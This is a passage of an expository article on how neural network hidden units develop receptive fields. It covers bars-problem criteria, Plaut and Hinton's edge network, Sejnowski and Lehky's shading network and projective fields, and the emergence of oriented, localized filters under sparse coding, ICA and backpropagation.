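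Spratling used two criteria to decide whether a network had learned a bar. The weight criterion required a unit to have strong weights on every pixel of the bar and much weaker weights on other bars. The response criterion required the unit that responded most to the bar, shown alone, to differ from the unit that responded most to each other bar. The network met the response criterion for all bars after 2,000 presentations but needed 6,000 to meet the weight criterion. When he flipped each pixel of the 5 by 5 images with a probability of 10 per cent, the network still met the response criterion for all ten bars in every run, but it met the weight criterion for between 9.6 and 9.9 bars on average. A unit can evidently detect a bar reliably even if one or two of its weights are wrong.

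In a more recent method, each unit optimises measures of the information it shares with the image and with other units. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) describes 300 runs in which eight units learned from images made of eight bars. In 298 runs, each unit represented a different bar. In the other two, two units represented the same bar and one bar had no unit. Even in the successful runs, most units had weak traces of other bars in their receptive fields. These extra weights counteracted the effect that signals from other units had on the output, so a trace of a second bar did not mean that the unit detected it.

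Spratling's criteria require individual units to match individual bars, so a network that represented every bar accurately by a pattern over several units could still fail. The scores therefore don't show that networks in general tend to use one unit for each bar. *Cognitive computation with autonomously active neural networks* (2009) describes a network of roughly this kind, trained on the 5 by 5 version. It has ten overlapping groups of units, and the groups, rather than single units, learn to respond to particular bars. Units 0, 1, 2 and 11 form one group and units 2, 3, 4 and 13 form another, so unit 2 helps represent two different bars.

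Spratling also warns that success on the bars problem is unlikely to predict success on more realistic tasks. Real images do not consist of 16 independent parts, and nobody knows in advance how many units a network would need to give each part its own unit.

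## A network that reports edges and a network that reads shading

In the bars problem, the images consist of bars, and a successful network has one unit for each. Hidden units don't always match the task this closely. In 1987 researchers described a network that learned to report edges but did not develop edge detectors, and a second network that developed them although it was never shown an edge. Both networks learned by backpropagation, and each had a single hidden layer small enough to inspect unit by unit.

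### Reporting the position of an edge

In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) gave their network images of 15 by 15 pixels. In each image, one straight edge ran all the way across, separating a dark region from a light one. The network had to report the orientation of the edge, θ, and its perpendicular distance from the centre of the image, ρ. Its 225 inputs fed 18 hidden units, which fed 36 output units.

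They generated a new edge for every trial, with an orientation between 0 and 360 degrees and a distance between −6 and 6. The full circle of orientations presumably lets the code record which side is light, because turning an edge by 180 degrees exchanges the two sides. The brightness of the dark side, d, was a random number between 0 and 0.6, and the brightness of the light side, l, lay between d + 0.4 and 1. Each pixel then had the brightness

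d + (l − d) / (1 + e^(−x/0.25)),

where x is the pixel's distance from the edge, positive on the light side. This formula blurs the edge slightly. A pixel exactly on the edge is halfway between dark and light, and one pixel further on the change is 98 per cent complete.

The 36 output units formed a 6 by 6 grid, with orientation along one side and distance along the other. Most edges fall between grid points, so Plaut and Hinton placed a bell-shaped blur around the true values of θ and ρ and used its height at each grid point as the target for that unit. If they had required only the nearest unit to be active, a tiny movement of the edge would sometimes have switched the correct answer from one unit to another.

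If the blur has a width (σ) of one grid step, then along one of the two coordinates an edge at 2.49 steps should produce 0.89 in unit 2 and 0.88 in unit 3, and an edge at 2.51 should produce the same values in reverse. An edge at 2.3 should produce 0.96 and 0.78. The relative values of neighbouring units therefore show where the edge lies between them, which makes the blurred code more precise than the grid spacing. The designers imposed this coarse code but left the code in the hidden layer to the learning procedure.

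After long training, the network performed the task almost perfectly, but Plaut and Hinton observed from the weights that its hidden units "do not look like edge detectors". Many had a centre-surround receptive field, like one of the solutions to the T-C problem and like the cells that send signals from the retina to the brain. The code was distributed in the sense of the 1986 chapter, because each edge activated many hidden units and each hidden unit helped to detect many edges.

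The receptive fields were also wide. Plaut and Hinton attribute this to each image having only one edge, which let a unit combine information from the whole image without mixing up two edges. The 1986 chapter's rule of thumb for the width of zones in a coarse code leads to the same conclusion.

The presence of a single object is probably only part of the reason, because another network in the same paper was also given one object at a time, a sound track, but developed more concentrated fields. Its 54 inputs represented the energy in six sound frequencies at nine times, and it had to decide whether a noisy track was level or rose at the beginning, which it did correctly in 97.8 per cent of cases. The weights of the units that signalled a rise lay mainly on the inputs where a rise could occur, which contained nearly all the useful information. A long edge affects the brightness of pixels all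 over the image, so a unit does better if it uses them all.

### How round receptive fields can convey an orientation

A short calculation shows how units with no preferred orientation can still transmit one. Suppose the weights of a centre-surround unit add up to zero. Uniform light then has no effect on it, and its response to a straight edge depends only on the contrast and on how far the edge is from the unit's own centre. For a unit centred at the point (p, q), that distance is

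p cos θ + q sin θ − ρ,

with positive values if the centre is on the light side. The table gives the distances for three such units and three edges, all one pixel from the centre of the image.

| Edge | Unit at (0, 0) | Unit at (4, 0) | Unit at (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0° | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| θ = 45° | −1 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| θ = 90° | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The central unit responds equally to all three edges, and the other two respond differently as the edge turns. The three distances together determine θ and ρ. In practice a network would need more units, because a centre-surround unit gives no response when the edge passes through its centre or is far away.

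These units could mislead an experimenter who rotated an edge about the centre of the image. The unit at (4, 0) would produce a tuning curve, because the rotation moves the edge toward the unit and then away. If the experimenter rotated the edge about the unit's centre, the curve would be flat.

### Eighteen hidden units for 36 outputs

Plaut and Hinton described the hidden layer as a narrow channel, like the optic nerve. With 18 hidden units and 36 output positions, the network could not use the most obvious local code, which has one hidden unit for each position on the output grid. The design still allowed oriented units, since 18 broadly tuned edge detectors could have formed a coarse code.

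Later experiments suggest that a narrow layer may favour round, centre-surround receptive fields. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, trained convolutional networks to classify small greyscale photographs and varied the number of channels in the second layer. With 32 channels, the receptive fields in that layer were mostly oriented. With four, two or one, they were centre-surround, and mostly oriented fields appeared in the third layer. The round fields also appeared when every unit in the narrow layer had its own weights, so they depended on the limited number of units rather than the limited number of different filters.

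The comparison with the edge network is imperfect. When Lindsey and colleagues removed all the convolutional layers after the narrow one, the shapes of the receptive fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret. That version is the most similar to Plaut and Hinton's network, whose hidden layer feeds the output directly.

The round fields may instead be caused by the error signals rather than the narrow layer itself. In *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, Hanut and Kadmon (2025) kept every layer of a similar network at full width but restricted the number of independent error signals that reached the early layers, and centre-surround fields appeared. When they restored the narrow layer but sent it unrestricted errors from a late layer, the fields were oriented. Backpropagation gives each hidden unit one error signal, so a layer with few units also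 receives few error signals, and results from the edge network can't distinguish the two explanations. Training it again with 36, 100 and 500 hidden units would at least show whether the round fields depend on having only 18.

### Curvature from shading

The second network came from Terrence Sejnowski and Sidney Lehky. Neuroscientists generally assumed that the oriented cells Hubel and Wiesel had discovered find the boundaries of objects. But Sejnowski and Lehky pointed out in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (1987) that boundaries are rare in images, even though most cells in the visual cortex prefer oriented bars and edges. These cells also respond, less strongly, to gradual changes in brightness. Sejnowski and Lehky wanted to know whether these weaker responses could help, for instance, in working out the shape of a surface from its shading.

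They described shape by curvature. At any point, a smooth surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The amounts of bending in these two directions are the principal curvatures. On a cylinder, the smaller one is zero because the surface is straight along its length.

Sejnowski and Lehky generated 2,000 images of matte surfaces shaped like domes or bowls. The images differed in the surface's two curvatures, its direction of greatest curvature, its position and the direction of the light. None of them contained a sharp boundary, so shading was the only cue. Because a dome lit from above can look like a bowl lit from below, they always placed the light above. They also gave the two curvatures of each surface the same sign, which excluded saddles.

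The 122 inputs were centre-surround units, like cells in the retina. Half responded to light in the centre of their field and half to darkness there, and both kinds covered the same 61 positions in a hexagonal array. These inputs fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units arranged in four rows of six. The six columns represented different orientations of the direction of greatest curvature, and their tuning curves overlapped. Two rows represented the smaller curvature and two the larger, with one row in each pair for convex surfaces and the other for concave ones. Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledged that the network represented the amount of curvature poorly because the tuning of the rows did not overlap.

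After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and the network also gave good values for new images. Most of the hidden units had developed oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells in the visual cortex. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, called the similarity surprising because neuroscientists had never associated such fields with shading.

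The two networks differ in more than their tasks:

| | Edge network | Shading network |
|---|---|---|
| Images | One straight edge | One smooth curved surface |
| Inputs | 225 pixels | 122 centre-surround units |
| Hidden units | 18 | 27 |
| Output units | 36, for orientation and distance | 24, for orientation and curvature |
| Common receptive field | Centre-surround | Oriented |

The hidden units in the shading network received signals that had already passed through round receptive fields. In the networks that Lindsey and colleagues trained, most units in the layer after the centre-surround units were also oriented, and these took input mainly from round units lined up along their preferred edge. Some of the contrast between the edge and shading networks could therefore come from their different inputs rather than from the difference between edges and shading.

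### Why a bar detector responds to a dome

The mathematics of shading makes the oriented fields less surprising. A matte surface looks brightest where it faces the light. Let x and y be distances from the top of a dome along its two principal directions, with curvatures k₁ and k₂. If the light comes from the direction (a, b, c), where c is the component towards the viewer, the brightness near the top is approximately

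c + a·k₁x + b·k₂y − (c/2)(k₁²x² + k₂²y²).

The sideways components of the light, a and b, affect only the terms in x and y, which describe a steady change in brightness across the image. A centre-surround unit whose weights add to zero cancels such a change, because the extra light on one side of its field offsets the missing light on the other. Sejnowski and Lehky chose these inputs partly for this reason, describing them as second-derivative operators that tend to compensate for changes in the direction of the light.

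The remaining terms describe how quickly the gradient changes, which Norman and Todd (2025), in *Qualitative shape from shading*, call luminance curvature. The simplest oriented detector, with columns of −1, 2 and −1, measures luminance curvature in one direction. For the dome, the detector's sum is 3c·k₁². Suppose the light comes from the viewer's direction, so c is 1, and the curvatures of the dome are 0.2 across the columns and 0.1 along them. The vertical detector's sum is then 0.12, and the sum of the same detector turned on its side is 0.03. The two detectors respond to the dome much as they would to a faint, broad vertical bar, and the ratio between their responses depends on the dome's shape and not on the strength of the light.

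A sharp bright line produces a sum of 6 in the same detector, 50 times as much as the dome. With a bias of −4 and a ReLU, the detector would respond to the line but not to the dome. The bias can therefore determine whether a unit with these weights transmits any information about shading.

The squares in the formula are the same for a dome and a bowl. Light from above shades the top and bottom of the surface differently, and the network has to use that difference to tell the two shapes apart. Direction of curvature and sign of curvature therefore require different information from the same image, and different hidden units detected each one.

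### Projective fields

Sejnowski and Lehky identified the jobs from the connections between the hidden units and the output units. A unit that provides information about direction should excite some columns and inhibit others, with similar effects in every row. A unit that distinguishes domes from bowls should affect the convex and concave rows differently, with similar effects in every column. They found both patterns, and a few units with a third:

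| Receptive field | Pattern of output weights | Information provided |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly oriented | Differs between columns | Direction of greatest curvature |
| Mostly oriented | Differs between convex and concave rows | Whether the surface is convex or concave |
| Circular | Differs between rows for larger and smaller curvature | Apparently the ratio of the two curvatures |

Sejnowski and Lehky proposed the name "projective field" for a unit's output connections, by analogy with the receptive field. They argued that a receptive field shows what activates a unit but not what its activity contributes to the network's answer. For example, two hidden units could have the same vertical-bar receptive field, but one might excite the column for a particular orientation in all four rows, while the other excites all the convex outputs and inhibits all the concave ones. The units would respond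 identically to every image, so an experiment that recorded only their responses could not distinguish them. Switching off the first would mainly disturb the network's answers about direction, while switching off the second would make it confuse domes with bowls.

The same approach applies to the edge network. The centre-surround unit at (p, q) responds most strongly to edges that pass close to its centre on one side. Those edges lie near the curve ρ = p cos θ + q sin θ, so the unit should excite outputs along a wave across the 6 by 6 grid. Its receptive field looks like that of a spot detector, although no spots were among the network's inputs. Its projective field would show that it indicates an edge passing near a certain point.

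The term later spread to convolutional networks. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) calculates a unit's projective field as the block of positions it reaches in the next layer, such as a 2-by-2 block. The network's design determines the size of that block, whereas Sejnowski and Lehky's interpretation depended on the connection weights, which come from training.

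Their evidence has limits. They found the same three types of unit in many training runs with different starting weights, so the result was not an accident of one run. But some receptive fields were irregular, and they suspected that combinations of units might provide information that single units did not reveal. They also concluded that about 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. The others developed no useful pattern of connections and could be removed without any loss. That shows which units the network did not need, but confirming what the oriented units did would require removing each type in turn and comparing the errors.

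### Whether the shading units detect bars

One can reply that a unit tuned to bars carries information about orientation whatever the network uses it for. If its response rises as a bar turns towards the vertical, another unit could use that response to help work out the bar's angle, whatever the first unit's projective field is.

Sejnowski and Lehky's tests support the reply. They trained the network only on smooth surfaces, then showed it bars of light that varied in position, orientation, width and length. Every output unit had a tuning curve for the bar's orientation, so information about orientation had evidently passed through the hidden layer. The output units responded evenly across their receptive fields, as complex cells do, because they combined hidden units with the same preferred orientation but different arrangements of light and dark regions. Their responses fell when a bar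 became too long.

Orientation is useful in smooth shading too. *Characterizing Ambiguity in Light Source Invariant Shape from Shading* (2013) calculates shape starting from a map of how lines of equal brightness run across the image of a surface. A population of orientation-tuned cells could produce this map, because each cell responds most strongly when the line at its position runs in its preferred direction. *On Qualitative Shape Inferences* (2020) takes the same approach but notes that researchers disagree about whether lines of equal brightness are the right foundation. If they are, a cell that helps to find shape from shading does so by signalling an orientation.

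The reply therefore establishes that "oriented detector" fairly describes the shading units' responses, but not that the units are edge detectors in the sense neuroscientists usually intended, which includes the purpose of finding boundaries. The output units stand for curvature, so when a bar activates them, the network in effect reports a curved surface where there is none. In the units that separate domes from bowls, the preferred orientation has little influence on the direction the network reports.

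Receptive fields are especially weak evidence about a unit's purpose because many tasks produce similar ones. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) lists the shading network alongside networks that encode natural images and networks that classify photographs, all of which developed oriented edge receptive fields.

Two experiments on an artificial network could separate the information a unit contains from how the network uses it. One could freeze the hidden layer of the shading network and train new outputs to report the orientation of bars. Good performance would show that the hidden units contain this information, but not that the original outputs used it. One could also switch off the oriented units with a particular projective field and test the original network on shaded surfaces. If the units for convexity do what their output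 weights suggest, removing them should cause errors about domes and bowls while leaving the reported directions mostly intact.

The equivalent question about the brain is harder, because a cortical cell may send its output to several places and serve a different purpose in each. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing cortical cells with curved surfaces. *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey* (Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard, 2009) reports such a test in V4, a later visual area than the one with simple cells. The monkeys saw eight solid shapes, each lit from four directions, along with flat control images. The cells were broadly selective for both the shape and the direction of the light. Shading therefore affects cells in V4, but the experiment doesn't show what the simple cells contribute.

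The shading network also had an easier task than an animal does. Norman and Todd point out that real surfaces are seldom perfectly matte and that real scenes contain cast shadows, reflections and several sources of light. In their experiments, people marked ridges and valleys close to where the surface curved most sharply, and their marks matched the brightest and darkest parts of the image much less closely. The shading network shows that oriented units can help recover shape under simple lighting, but it is much weaker evidence that cortical cells do this in ordinary scenes.

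Researchers can now examine output connections directly in a small brain. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used a wiring map of the fruit fly's visual system to study three types of Dm3 cell. From their inputs, he predicted elongated receptive fields in three orientations. Each type connects preferentially to another type of cell whose input branches run roughly at right angles to its own, and those cells feed neurons that lead to the central brain. From this pattern, Seung proposed that the circuit analyses the form of objects, with the last neurons combining several oriented features. No one had yet recorded how Dm3 cells respond to any visual stimulus.

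## Networks trained to encode natural images

The networks described so far learned from artificial images, such as grids of lines or computer-generated surfaces. Photographs of natural scenes such as forests are less orderly, with curved and broken edges of many sizes. In the mid-1990s, two groups trained networks on small patches of such photographs without labels. Both obtained units that were oriented and confined to a small part of the patch, although the training objectives rewarded only an efficient code, not the detection of lines or edges.

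### A cost for errors and a cost for activity

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated each patch as a sum of small pictures called basis functions. Each unit has one basis function, and the unit's activity determines how much of it goes into the sum:

I(x, y) ≈ Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y).

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel, φᵢ is the basis function of unit i, and aᵢ is that unit's activity, which can be positive or negative. If we treat the rebuilt patch as the network's output, a unit's basis function is its projective field.

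Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't determine what the units learn, because many sets of basis functions can rebuild any patch. Single pixels can do it, for example. Olshausen and Field therefore minimised a cost with two parts:

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets the size of the penalty and σ is a scaling constant. The results were similar with |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) as the function S, because all three penalise one strongly active unit less than several weakly active units with the same total squared activity. For example, with S = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, S is log 5 ≈ 1.6 for one unit with an activity of 2, but totals 4 log 2 ≈ 2.8 for four units with an activity of 1. Minimising the two parts together produces a sparse code, in which only a few units are active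 for each patch.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the basis functions stay fixed while the activities for the current patch settle according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(aᵢ/σ).

bᵢ is the sum of the pixels weighted by the unit's basis function. Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between the basis functions of units i and j, so the middle term makes units with similar basis functions compete. The last term pulls every activity towards zero.

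Suppose two basis functions have an overlap of 0.8, and the patch is identical to the first. The weighted sums are 1 and 0.8, so both units would respond strongly in an ordinary ReLU layer. With S = |x|, σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the activities instead settle at 0.9 and 0. Once the first unit has accounted for most of the patch, the second unit's remaining input is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, which is less than the penalty of 0.1.

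In the second step the activities stay fixed and each basis function changes by

Δφᵢ(x, y) = η⟨aᵢ[I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩,

where Î is the reconstruction, η is a small constant and the angle brackets stand for an average over many patches. An active unit's basis function thus absorbs a little of whatever the reconstruction missed. Olshausen and Field also rescaled the basis functions during training so that every unit's activity kept the same variance. Otherwise the network could have escaped the penalty by making the basis functions larger and the activities smaller.

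### What the sparse coding network learned

Olshausen and Field took their training images, patches of 16 by 16 pixels, from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Coarse patterns account for most of the variation in brightness in such photographs, and so for most of the squared error. Olshausen and Field compensated by first boosting the finer patterns, which is called whitening. They also removed the very finest patterns. They started 192 basis functions at random values and updated them after every 100 patches. The functions were stable after about 4,000 updates.

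The vast majority of the basis functions became oriented and confined to one part of the patch. The exceptions were those for the coarsest patterns. As a set, they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells in the visual cortex. Their average bandwidth, the range of stripe widths to which a unit responds, was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. (An octave is a doubling.)

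The activities also became sparser. A common measure of sparseness is excess kurtosis, which for a quantity u with a mean of zero is

⟨u⁴⟩/⟨u²⟩² − 3.

Kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and positive for one whose values are usually near zero but occasionally very large. Olshausen and Field report that it rose from 7 with random basis functions to 20 with the learned ones, at a reconstruction error equal to 10 per cent of the variance in the images. The starting value was already high because the penalty pushes activities towards zero whatever the basis functions are.

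The units compete, so their basis functions do not fully determine how they respond. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped the receptive fields directly, as a physiologist might, by presenting a spot at every position. The maps closely resembled the basis functions.

They also trained the network on three kinds of artificial image, each made by adding a few components from a larger collection. The components were single pixels in the first kind, gratings that covered the whole patch in the second, and Gabor filters in the third. The network recovered the right components each time. Since the same method can learn single pixels, which have no orientation, and gratings, which are not confined, the penalty on activity doesn't produce orientation or confinement by itself. The oriented, confined basis functions learned from photographs must therefore reflect something about the photographs.

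### Why principal components cover the whole patch

Earlier attempts had often relied on principal component analysis. This method finds the pattern along which the image patches vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. When Olshausen and Field applied it to patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the patterns extended over the whole patch, and most resembled no known receptive field in the cortex.

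The reason is that principal component analysis uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. In a large collection of photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends on how far apart they are and hardly at all on where in the patch they lie. Consider a ring of N pixels in which the covariance of two pixels is c(d), where d is the distance between them. The principal components are the patterns that the table of covariances leaves unchanged except for a constant factor. Any wave that fits around the ring has this property:

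Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(2πkj/N) = [Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/N)] × cos(2πki/N).

The factor in square brackets is the same for every pixel i. This holds for any function c, so the components are waves around the entire ring even if only neighbouring pixels are correlated. In a two-dimensional image they are striped patterns that fill the patch.

The first few principal components of natural images look oriented, but Olshausen and Field attribute this to the small number of coarse waves that make up those components. They checked this with images that had waves of the same amplitudes as natural scenes but random phases, so each wave was shifted sideways by a random amount. These images look like noise and contain no edges, yet their principal components looked identical to those of natural images.

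Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain why the edges make no difference. The pairwise correlations in an image determine the amplitudes of the waves that make it up, while the remaining statistics, which involve three or more pixels, correspond to the phases. At an edge, waves of many widths line up. Shuffling the phases destroys this alignment but leaves every pairwise correlation unchanged.

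Two sets of four-pixel images show that pairwise correlations do not capture all the structure in images. In set A, one pixel is +2 or −2 and the other three are 0. In set B, the pixels have values of 1 and −1, arranged in one of the patterns + + + +, + + − −, + − + − or + − − +, or the negative of one of these. All the possibilities within a set are equally likely. In both sets, every pixel has a variance of 1 and no two pixels are correlated, so the variance is the same in every direction and principal component analysis cannot single one out.

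| Unit | Output in set A | Excess kurtosis | Output in set B | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one pixel | 0 in three quarters of images, otherwise ±2 | 1 | Always ±1 | −2 |
| Weights of ½ on all four pixels | Always ±1 | −2 | 0 in three quarters of images, otherwise ±2 | 1 |

A method that looks for high kurtosis would choose confined units for set A and units that cover the whole image for set B.

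### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski obtained oriented units by requiring the outputs to be statistically independent, a much stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If outputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance, any rotation of them is also uncorrelated, so infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the weaker condition. Principal component analysis gives one of these sets, up to scale. Symmetric whitening gives another, in which every unit has the same tiny centre-surround receptive field at a different position. Independent component analysis searches for the set of weights whose outputs are as independent as possible.

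Their network computes the outputs u = Wx from the pixels x and passes each one through an S-shaped function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). It then adjusts the weights to maximise the joint entropy of the y values, which is high when the outputs use their whole range evenly and do not duplicate one another. The learning rule is

ΔW ∝ [1 + (1 − 2y)uᵀ]W,

where the first 1 in the brackets stands for the identity matrix. The weights stop changing when, for every two different units, the average of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ is zero. Since 2y − 1 equals u/2 − u³/24 + …, this condition involves averages such as uᵢ³uⱼ as well as the ordinary correlation uᵢuⱼ. The S-shaped function is what makes the network sensitive to higher-order statistics.

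Bell and Sejnowski trained an independent component analysis network on 17,595 whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Most of the 144 units became oriented filters confined to a small part of the patch. The average kurtosis of the units' outputs was 10.04, compared with 4.5 for symmetric whitening and 3.74 for principal components. Training from random weights or on unwhitened patches gave similar results but took longer.

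Nearly all of Bell and Sejnowski's units responded most strongly to fine detail, unlike Olshausen and Field's. When Bell and Sejnowski used the other group's images, which had been filtered differently, they obtained basis functions at several scales. Part of the difference therefore came from how the two groups prepared the photographs.

Whether a unit counts as spatially confined can also depend on which of its weights one examines. For the original photographs, the weights from the pixels to a unit were confined to part of the patch, but the unit's basis function, the pattern it would add when rebuilding the patch, looked like an edge running through the whole patch.

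Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, interpreted sparse coding as fitting a probability model to the images and showed that it is formally related to Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm. Penalizing activity amounts to assuming that most activities are close to zero, and Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that their S-shaped function builds in a similar assumption. The agreement between the two methods' results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

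But other kinds of network produce similar units. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes a network that learns the probability distribution of its inputs. Its 196 receptive fields, learned from whitened patches of 14 by 14 pixels, were fairly similar to those from independent component analysis. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, used Hebbian and anti-Hebbian rules much like Földiák's, plus a rule that kept each unit's activity low and sparse. With these rules, their network learned Gabor-like receptive fields from photographs and one unit for each bar from the bars problem.

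### Confined receptive fields without a sparsity penalty

Image classifiers trained by backpropagation also develop oriented, confined receptive fields, usually without an added term that rewards sparse or independent activity. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) looked for the simplest conditions under which confinement appears in this way.

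They used a fully connected network, with 28 by 28 inputs and 100 hidden units, so nothing in its design favoured small receptive fields. To make an image, they first drew a smooth random pattern z from a Gaussian distribution and then computed each pixel as

xᵢ = ψ(g·zᵢ)/Z(g).

The function ψ is S-shaped and levels off at both ends, and Z(g) keeps the variance of the pixels at 1. When g is small, the image is almost Gaussian and looks blurred. When g is large, most pixels are close to one of two values, with sharp boundaries between light and dark regions. The network had to distinguish images with small regions from images with larger ones. Its labels contained no information about positions or orientations.

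The network learned to classify more than 98 per cent of the images correctly. About half of the hidden units came to detect the images with larger regions, and these units had confined receptive fields. The other half had wave-like weights that covered the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt measured confinement with the inverse participation ratio:

Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)².

If n of a unit's weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/n. The ratio is therefore about 0.001 for a unit with equal weights on all 784 pixels, and 0.1 if only ten pixels have equal, nonzero weights.

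As a control, they trained the same network on Gaussian images with exactly the same pairwise correlations. Accuracy was only slightly lower, and the hidden units again divided into two groups, but none had a confined receptive field. Pairwise correlations were therefore enough for the network to do the task, but not for it to develop confined receptive fields.

To find the mechanism, Ingrosso and Goldt analysed a single unit with a simplified nonlinear function. Its average weight change has two parts, which we can write schematically as

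dw/dt = α·Cw + β·ΔT(w, w, w).

C is the table of pairwise covariances. ΔT is the fourth-order cumulant, which describes relationships among four pixels that pairwise correlations don't account for. It is zero for Gaussian images. The first part alone leads to a combination of a few waves, for much the same reason that principal components are waves. When Ingrosso and Goldt left out the second part, the receptive field was not confined at any value of g. With both parts, it became more confined as g increased. They also broke the cumulant into its dominant patterns, as principal component analysis does with a covariance table. These patterns were also confined, and their width closely followed that of the receptive field.

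The higher-order statistics affected the error only late in training. Early on, the error was the same on the sharp images as on the Gaussian ones. The two errors began to differ at about the time the receptive fields became localized. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports that networks trained on a different family of artificial images also learned the simpler statistics first and the higher-order ones later.

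The images in these experiments are much simpler than photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification had not developed confined receptive fields without special techniques. Their result shows that backpropagation can produce such fields from suitable data, but not that it usually does.

### Which input statistics are needed

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out the requirements more exactly for a network with one ReLU unit and the same kind of task. They assumed that distant pixels are almost independent, that the statistics are the same at every position, and that an image and its negative are equally likely. Early in training, the weights then follow

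(2/τ) dw/dt ≈ φ(r) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w.

Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and τ sets the learning speed. For pixels with a variance of 1, r is the correlation between each pixel and the unit's summed input, measured over the class with the larger regions. The second term mainly limits the size of the weights, so the function φ determines the shape of the receptive field.

For Gaussian pixels, φ is a straight line, so a pixel with a correlation of 0.8 gets four times the push of one with a correlation of 0.2. For pixels that are either +1 or −1, the formula in the paper gives φ(0.2) = 0.16 and φ(0.8) = 0.82, a ratio of about five. The pixels most correlated with the unit therefore gain disproportionate weight, and because they are adjacent, the receptive field shrinks to one region. If φ instead flattens out at high correlations, it limits the growth of the strongest region,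 and the weights end up flat or wave-like.

Whether φ bends upwards or downwards depends mainly on the excess kurtosis of the individual pixel values. According to Lufkin and colleagues, sufficiently negative kurtosis produces confined receptive fields and sufficiently positive kurtosis prevents them. The lowest possible value is −2, for pixels with two equally likely values. Their simulations agree with this, including those with ten hidden units, which the mathematics does not cover:

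| Network | Excess kurtosis of pixels | Receptive fields |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | −2 | Confined |
| Ten units, fixed output weights | −0.93 | Confined |
| Ten units, trained output weights | −1.17 | Some confined, some wave-like |
| One unit | About 0 | Wave-like |
| Ten units, fixed or trained output weights | 3.28 | Wave-like |
| Independent component analysis | 7.66 | Confined |

In the two-valued case, the equation also predicted where the receptive field would form. The predicted and simulated peaks coincided exactly in 26 of 28 runs with different starting weights.

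A non-Gaussian distribution isn't sufficient. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, apart from unusual special cases, a single unit learns a wave from any "elliptical" distribution, one in which equally probable images lie on ellipses around the average. Some of these distributions are far from Gaussian. In one test, the unit learned a wave even though its summed input had infinite kurtosis.

Independent component analysis works with positive or negative kurtosis, as long as it isn't zero, whereas the trained networks needed it to be negative (last row of the table). Whitened photographs seem to have positive kurtosis. Each output of Bell and Sejnowski's symmetric whitening is essentially one whitened pixel, and the average kurtosis of those outputs was 4.5. The theory therefore explains how training on a particular family of artificial images can produce confined receptive fields, but it doesn't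 yet explain why networks trained on photographs have them. Lufkin and colleagues suggest using natural images to study the disagreement with independent component analysis.

The theory also leaves out orientation. Most of the simulated images were one-dimensional rows of pixels, where a unit cannot have an orientation, and Lufkin and colleagues report that they observed no orientation selectivity. They suggest that noise in the units might help produce it, as noise does in an earlier model of efficient coding.

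### From artificial images back to photographs

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) connected the theory more closely to real images in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* by tracking the first layers of three convolutional networks as they learned to classify photographs. The excess kurtosis of the units' summed inputs stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, Gabor-like filters formed during the same period. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these networks find oriented filters as independent component analysis does, by moving towards non-Gaussian directions. With Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial images, the kurtosis of the summed inputs fell as the receptive fields became confined, another sign that those images differ importantly from photographs.

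Ricci and colleagues also proved that FastICA, the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis, needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find one non-Gaussian direction among d dimensions. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can do this with about d² samples if one smooths its objective in a way that suits the data. For patches of 1,000 pixels, ignoring constant factors, that is a trillion samples for FastICA and a million for stochastic gradient descent. FastICA does much better on photographs than this worst case implies, which Ricci and colleagues attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are.

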